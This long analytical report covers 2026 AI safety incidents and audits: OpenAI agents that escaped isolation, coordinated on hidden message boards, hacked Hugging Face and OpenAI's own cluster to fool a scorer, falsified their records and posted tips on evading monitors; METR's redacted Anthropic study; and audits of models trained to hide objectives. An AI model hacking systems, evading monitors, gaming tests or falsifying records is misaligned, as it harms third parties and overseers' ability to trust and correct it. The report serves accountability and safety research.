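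The breach shows that the habit he described extends beyond product launches, since the prototype was never meant for release. OpenAI found a fault in July, repaired it and carried on, then learned from the next failure that the repair was inadequate. That way of working did limited damage with a flattering chatbot, but when agents can break into other companies' systems, the next failure may harm people outside OpenAI.

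Robinson knew better than almost anyone what OpenAI's safety reports contained and left out, and he criticized the company under his own name. But his quoted criticism is about the company's general approach. He did not identify a launch for which OpenAI had skipped a test, or say that any of the 12 safety reports was misleading. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That is probably true, but it doesn't really answer him, because a company can keep strengthening its practices by fixing them after each failure, which is the approach he objects to.

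### Whether the rules or the public failure held models back

In 2026 OpenAI shut down the prototype, paused training, delayed Astra and gave up GPT-6.1, which a lab that always put speed first would not have done. It found Astra's hacking ability in its own tests before any customer could use the model, and tightened its internal controls as a result.

For July and August, though, the dates suggest that the public failure influenced OpenAI more than the rules did. The warnings in May and early July led to repairs, and the hacking tests resumed within days. OpenAI paused training only after it had found its agents inside another company's systems. It already had the monitors that it then made compulsory, and it could have used them on the hacking tests from the start. The promise to halt development had no visible effect, because OpenAI never said that the breach models had reached the Critical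 level, and by the time it said that Astra had, it had finished its preparations.

It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done if the breach had stayed secret. OpenAI's own systems raised the alert on 19 July, so the company would probably have found the agents even if Hugging Face had said nothing. The finding about Astra came 17 days after the disclosure and might have caused some delay by itself. But the disclosure and the finding were so close together that nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

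A scandal can also make a lab careful without changing its priorities. In the two-lab game, a lab has less reason to rush when it is more likely to be caught or would suffer more if it were, and after July both were true of OpenAI. If OpenAI was cautious only for that reason, its caution should fade as public attention does. The decision on GPT-6.1 shows that it was still cautious in late September, but attention was still high then, with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month and politicians still demanding action. Withholding a model in a quieter period, just after a rival's launch, would be stronger evidence that OpenAI's standards hold without the pressure of a recent public failure.

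## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's decisions that summer comes from OpenAI, but there is a second source on the breach itself. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what its agents had done while its own inquiry was still under way. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might misbehave. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

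*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes at length the terms of the investigation, which determine how far readers can rely on it.

### Seven questions about the agents

On 28 July METR published a list of what outsiders should examine after an incident like this. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for the researchers to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six closely resemble questions on METR's list.

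OpenAI also set the period studied, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The company said its agents first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Those dates are sensible limits for a study of the attack alone, but the agents' misbehaviour started earlier and continued afterwards.

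| Out of scope | What is known from other sources |
|---|---|
| Agents' unauthorised message boards during training | OpenAI has said that they existed from May |
| The compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | OpenAI has described it briefly |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked | OpenAI's own estimates |
| OpenAI's inquiry and its planned remedies | OpenAI's account, with some checking by a security firm it engaged |
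| How training produced the behaviour | Very little |
| Whether the breach was part of a wider pattern | A similar episode on a German wiki, which became public in September |

The security firm was CrowdStrike, which helped to "validate key findings", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Platformer quotes OpenAI's statement that in the days after 13 July, agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster", and finds little else about this in the company's report. No outsider investigated that incident, though an attack on the systems a lab uses to run and contain its agents is arguably more worrying than an attack on another company.

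The cut-off also weakened the findings about the days before it. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, agents had administrator access to the system that stored them and could have deleted or changed some. The researchers thought this was unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check.

None of the seven questions was about decisions by OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI approved the restart of its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after its security team opened an incident. They had no mandate to ask who approved it, what that person knew about the agents, or whether a deadline played a part. Their report therefore can't settle whether OpenAI put speed ahead of safety, however well it covers the agents. OpenAI's own report didn't settle this either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace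 Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture.

OpenAI's extra question was fair, and the answer was yes. The developers of the hacking test, ExploitGym, estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the required method. Agents with an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to each other. This answer puts some of the blame on the test, but under the agreement, the researchers could not examine the main alternative explanation, OpenAI's training. One researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they so readily took orders from each other. Wijk and colleagues could report this remark but not investigate it.

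### Six days in three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. The researchers ended up making three.

| Visit in 2026 | New material | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then 200 more, and eventually a full copy of the main message board | Nothing with confidence |
| 5 and 6 August | Explanations of how OpenAI had selected the data | What kinds of messages agents sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
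| 15 and 16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | How the agents' main projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so nobody outside could tell how complete they were. To check, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They looked for the agents that had written those 15 messages and found the agent in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then put together a much fuller set, using a simple search that it explained to the researchers, and invited them back for a third visit.

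By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files. When they sampled another 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and most of the others to a likely author. They estimated they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

OpenAI deserves credit for collecting more data. On 3 August the researchers offered to publish with the data they had, as long as they could state its limits. OpenAI accepted at first, because collecting more would take substantial time. If it had not changed its mind, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would have missed one of the most important findings, the falsified records. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the team discovered them on its second-to-last day. Jackson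 and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote a post on X in which Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" during the last visit.

The findings changed so much between the fourth day and the sixth that they might have changed again by the tenth, and the researchers call their answers preliminary. But the last change came after their coverage rose from about 30% of the activity to over 90%, and going back to the same week of data could not raise it that much again. Anything else they might have found is in the material they had but did not have time to read.

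### What the access achieved

The public learned that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, that about 1,200 of them had found the message board, and that about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra had initially assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had spawned several helpers.

Most of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had got their test answers. She had also assumed that they were trying to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce them. This matters for preventing another incident, because locking up the answers would not have stopped these agents.

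OpenAI deserves some of the credit because it had revealed the message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) drew on both companies' and researchers' reports. But Mowshowitz, who read OpenAI's report and the outside report closely, thought OpenAI's mostly confirmed what people already knew, while the outside one astonished him.

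### The missing model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research prototype. The outside researchers could not question it because OpenAI had shut it down after the breach. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The researchers had less than black-box access to the prototype. They could study what it did that week, including the reasoning it produced during the attack, but they could not run it to see how it would behave under other conditions. With a working copy in a sealed environment, they could have given it the same test without the impossible tasks, or told it more firmly to stay within bounds, and counted how often it still attacked. Without such experiments, it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the test and how much from the model.

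OpenAI had a good reason to restrict access to a model that had just helped break into another company. It might also have wanted to protect research secrets, as one reader suggested in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Neither reason rules out supervised experiments on OpenAI's own premises. METR's published list had gone further, with searches of the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wanted experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers did neither, because the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

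### Using Sol to investigate Sol

The three researchers could not have read all the evidence. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long, and a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, assuming about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The researchers got most of the transcripts only for the last visit, which left them a combined six working days for about 1,200 transcripts.

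The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, this time worth about $400,000. OpenAI also turned off filters that had blocked some of the work and let the researchers process ten times as much text per minute.

Wijk and colleagues call these AI agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked samples by hand but had to trust much of the rest.

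Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the write-up made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

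The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. This matters most for their more reassuring findings, such as that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They based that finding largely on Sol's searches of the transcripts, and they didn't have time to read much of what its last search for evasion of security checks found. Their count of agents on the message board is much more reliable because it depends mainly on matching text.

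Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) argues that the common idea that humanity will have plenty of its own AI to use against a rogue AI "came up short" in its first real test. That seems too strong. The researchers would have learned far less in six days without Sol, and they might have avoided some of its bias by using another company's model. LessWrong readers pointed out that the report doesn't make clear whether OpenAI would have let them do so.

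### Redactions and the next invitation

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype.

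The researchers limited the damage from OpenAI's removals by negotiating wording to mark the gaps. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the marked places. OpenAI can still hide a fact under this arrangement, but it is harder to hide that something important is missing.

OpenAI also commented on drafts over more than three weeks, and the researchers changed the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone in response. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI could therefore use their findings in its report, but they could not point out errors or omissions in that report before publication.

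In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that their report might make those companies less willing to bring in outsiders next time. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stand by their substantive claims.

The researchers were honest to say so, and their worry is reasonable. OpenAI did not have to let anyone in, and if a harsh report led the next company to keep outsiders away, the public would know less about the next incident. But readers can't tell which sentences the researchers softened. They probably softened the tone more than the facts, since the report includes many facts that embarrass OpenAI, but its praise of the company is harder to trust.

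David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks this is a problem with the whole arrangement. "Their access is entirely at OpenAI’s discretion," he told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. He would rather have dozens of people from organisations that aren't cultivating a relationship with OpenAI, with as much time and access as they need. They would be freer to criticise, but somebody would have to force the company to admit them. Voluntary access is also least likely in the most serious cases, because a company that expects to look very bad can invite nobody.

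### An excellent precedent?

Wijk and colleagues think, with good reason, that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI brought them in early, gave them unredacted transcripts, made nine of its researchers available at a busy time, and supplied better data after they showed that the first set was inadequate. One LessWrong reader thought the investigation was limited but was still very glad to have it, since the alternative was a report by OpenAI alone.

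AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford thinks OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that Wildeford compared it to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage has already been destroyed and the investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Wildeford is right about the lack of time, but the comparison to destroyed wreckage is less exact. OpenAI did erase an earlier message board on 6 July, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before then. But it erased the board as part of a repair, several days before the attack on Hugging Face, and it encrypted the prototype rather than deleting it.

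The comparison with air accidents is more useful on the question of who sets the scope. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US government agency, investigates plane crashes. Airlines and manufacturers provide staff and technical knowledge, much as OpenAI's researchers helped METR, but the board decides which questions to ask and how far back to look. If it traced a crash to a bad repair months earlier, it would examine the repair and the people who approved it. At OpenAI, the evidence led back to the message boards in May and on to the break-in at the company's own research cluster, but the investigators had to stop at dates the company had chosen. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

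Cotra does not think good precedents are enough. According to Jackson and Ford, she wrote on X that people shouldn't have to rely on companies to voluntarily bring in investigators or share data. OpenAI did more than it had to, but the next company may not.

Less than two weeks after the report came out, a Reuters story showed how much the choice of scope had mattered. For roughly two months earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German site about programming, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story ran. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

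METR had wanted outside investigators to ask whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, but the agreement with OpenAI left that question out. Wijk and colleagues did hear from several researchers during their visits that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, and they reported this in a footnote. The details of the wiki came from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who had no access to OpenAI but could read the messages the agents had left on a public website.

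## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic and the redacted evidence

Two weeks before the report on OpenAI's agents came out, METR began a longer study at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors may produce new models faster than its staff can test them or outsiders review them. Outsiders can't track that pace by watching launches, since some of the models doing the work may never go on sale.

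METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time was equivalent to two and a half full-time employees. The three researchers at OpenAI had made three short visits. At Anthropic, METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment but had free use of the company's models, which it used this time mostly to analyse the data.

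*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR worked only from records and interviews, and did not ask to use the unreleased models. By contrast, Apollo had been able to question Astra but knew little about how OpenAI's research was going.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. The team called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

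The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because once models solve nearly all of it, better models can't score much higher. Epoch AI therefore designed a combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

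| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also uses redacted evidence | About twice, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method. The index has no natural unit, so someone has to decide whether a rise from 80% to 90% on an easy benchmark is a bigger advance than a rise from 10% to 20% on a hard one. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1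 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes what followed look faster.

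The data on unreleased models contradict the argument that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only public models could make that argument. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the data, which are probably the most useful thing the public got from METR's access.

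Even so, the public evidence alone is consistent with almost no acceleration. METR is more confident because of material that only it and Anthropic have seen.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if Anthropic is now progressing at twice the old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

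One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was not on this project and had not seen the redacted material, thinks a figure of around 10 is plausible. She reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays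 fixed, the work has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She then raises the figure somewhat because good ideas get harder to find. Her result agrees with the polls, but her calculation starts from METR's estimate of the acceleration, so it can't confirm that estimate.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a lab whose researchers can test more ideas will want to give them more computing power for experiments, separate from what it uses to train its main models. His formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits his conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

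The disagreement is partly about what to count, since Anthropic might not have wanted the extra experiments without AI to set them up. But it matters in practice because, as Tadepalli points out, if research compute causes much of the acceleration, a government could slow it by limiting that compute. METR may have an answer to him, but Cotra says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI.

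### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Based on the accounts by Bot Mutiny, Brinsa, Cotra and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the table divides the evidence roughly as follows.

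| Evidence METR saw | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index, including unreleased models | The trend, and METR's range of estimates |
| Interviews and staff polls | Some remarks and averages |
| Key intermediate measures of progress | That METR saw them |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a lab gets from the same computing power) | That METR saw them |
| Possible bottlenecks in research | METR's view that no obvious one will prevent further acceleration over the next year, but not the details |
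| Forecasts for future models | That METR saw them |
| Reasons for AI's 80% share | The estimate, but not the main reasons |

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's conclusions without the removed evidence, but argued that publishing it could hurt Anthropic commercially and help rivals speed up their research. METR reported the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

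Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That is probably right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another group with the same files might therefore have reached a different number.

METR insists on telling readers how much evidence is missing. Under its rules for this kind of work, it may disclose whether a company used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. Anthropic could keep its data secret, but only by accepting a prominent warning that most of the best evidence was gone. The rule does not help anyone judge the missing evidence, and METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

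### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra explains the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic removed the policy's general promise to pause in February, so the threshold now works mainly as a warning, which is useful only if the company gives it in time.

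Anthropic had described the speed-up several times before METR finished its study. The figures in this table do not all measure exactly the same thing, but each is relevant to whether progress had doubled.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Wording or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's system card for Mythos | "well short of" 2 |
| August | Risk report, public version | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
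| August | Risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic's securities filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Threshold met |

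METR (2026) quoted the April wording in a note that July, Mowshowitz reports the September figure, and Brinsa compares the two August texts. The public August text was not false, since Anthropic's central estimate was below 2 and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it expressed much more certainty than the private one. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic's data could not show whether the company had reached its own threshold of 2, yet the public text put the acceleration below it.

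In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold by then, which nobody could have concluded from the public report.

Anthropic's amended filing, five days later, came closer to METR's view but did not adopt it. The company said it had met the threshold, but based this conclusion on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy covers both expected and observed progress, so this reasoning is allowed. It also lets Anthropic say it met the threshold in November without conceding that it may have done so in July. The company had already told investors that it might cross the threshold soon, so the timing does not prove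 that METR's report changed Anthropic's position.

### How METR's role grew

A year earlier, METR had mostly checked arguments that Anthropic had written. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models in October 2025, reading drafts with and without redactions, and both the report and the review changed as a result. In March 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and found parts of the reasoning weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its confidence therefore came partly from the model's record after release, although a safety review should ideally come before release.

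In May, METR was harsher about the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR investigated this possibility that autumn.

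The February report also depended heavily on non-public evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not address whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. By November, METR was using the opening lines of its assessment to warn readers about missing evidence.

METR had meanwhile tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let METR read the models' raw chains of thought and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such a deployment very hard to stop. It expected the risk to grow within months, and in July OpenAI's agents broke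 into Hugging Face.

The four named companies could not veto the pilot's public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a participant approved the use of its non-public information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. METR also admits that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. As in the OpenAI report, it attributes these choices to its need for good relationships with the companies.

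METR needs the labs' permission to do this work, but it doesn't seem to need their money. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but kept the power to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

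### Does competition justify the secrecy?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the general case for this arrangement. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as computing power and training details, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

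This is a good argument for redacting the technical measures. A rival could use estimates of algorithmic progress to judge how much it stands to gain from better methods, and details of bottlenecks to decide where to put its best people. If the rival then went faster, every lab would have less time for safety work, so anyone who fears the race should want Anthropic to keep this information private.

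But the headline finding can also encourage a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns how strong its rivals are may take more risks, and Anthropic's rivals now know that it may have doubled its pace. Anthropic let METR publish the finding two weeks before selling shares to the public, when faster progress was good news for investors. The redactions protected Anthropic's commercial lead at least as much as they reduced the risk of a race. That is a reason to check Anthropic's explanation before accepting it, though the redactions may still be justified.

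The argument does not cover the wording of the August report. Competitors would have learned almost nothing about training models from the statement that the speed-up might exceed a factor of 2, but readers would have learned that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning line. By November, Anthropic was willing to let METR reveal this.

Anthropic could also keep its secrets from rivals without relying on a single outside reader. A second evaluator or government officials could examine the same files under the same confidentiality rules and say whether they agreed with METR's figure of 80%. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study and thought the redactions were an acceptable trade-off, but also wants Congress to demand the full report.

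Anthropic's case is weakest on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The original plan had METR check this split, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. OpenAI once promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and outsiders learned how little the team received only from former insiders. METR could have given the public a comparable figure for Anthropic without a leak. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the check, but rivals would have learned very little about how to build a better model from a single percentage.

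## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

METR could study Anthropic's records, but most outside testers can do little more than question a model. Researchers have tried to measure how much this limited access weakens an audit. They plant a fault in a model, or get it to lie, and check how often auditors with different kinds of access notice.

### The 2024 case against black-box audits

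In early 2024, outside testers of closed models usually had only black-box access, meaning they could send queries and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. With access to a model's internals, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, rather than guess. They can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. For example, to find out whether a model adjusts its answers to users' politics, they can check whether its internal state reveals if a user is liberal or conservative. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to be using that information. With black-box access, they could only collect cases in which the model didn't adjust its answers.

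In 2021, while lobbying the EU on AI rules, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

Their own case was a survey of techniques, though, and did not compare actual audits. Some of the best evidence came from image recognition, where an attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount. Words can't be changed that way, and the researchers acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models and then tried on the closed ones, so an auditor can sometimes work without the closed model's weights.

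Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access the minimum an audit needs. They saw an advantage in it, because the system's answers are sure to show how it behaves in practice. That is true only if the developer passes on the system's real answers, and Cen later helped test what happens when it doesn't.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game in which they gave a language model a hidden objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports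 that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only send queries did not.

This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it seems, because only one team worked without the weights, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. That team also lacked the training data, so its failure doesn't show whether it needed the weights or the data. If the data alone would have been enough, a lab could let auditors search the data and keep the weights to itself.

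The researchers also introduced a method that doesn't require access to the model's weights. They had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model that has learned to hide information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

### The same game with 56 models

Human teams are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which made more than 11,000 audits.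 In each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could do | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat normally | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Have the model write as the user, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's reply, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
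| Push the model's internal state towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the second AI. Without it, the agent did no better with the three black-box tools than by just chatting, partly because it rarely used the tools well.

White-box tools did help with the models easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable themes. For a model biased against AI regulation, it picked out themes such as AI governance, and the agent then found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. But with the best black-box tools, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16.

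The agent did worst with the honesty tool because the tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. On the models that hid their behaviour best, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results count against the idea that more access always improves an audit, but they don't prove that access to a model's internals is useless. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence it had. A human expert or a stronger agent might have done better. In a different game, auditors with black-box access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

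The black-box tools that worked best also need more access than a chat window gives, because the auditor has to control the raw text the model receives. A lab could give auditors this control without revealing its weights, but a tester with an ordinary account might not have it.

### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal and Cen of Carnegie Mellon University and Ho of Stanford asked in November 2026 whether an auditor with little access might make up for it with more queries or more computing power, as they suspected. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many examples it got, and how large it was.

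| | Fairness | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Is this the model's real answer to the query? | Is this reply a lie? |
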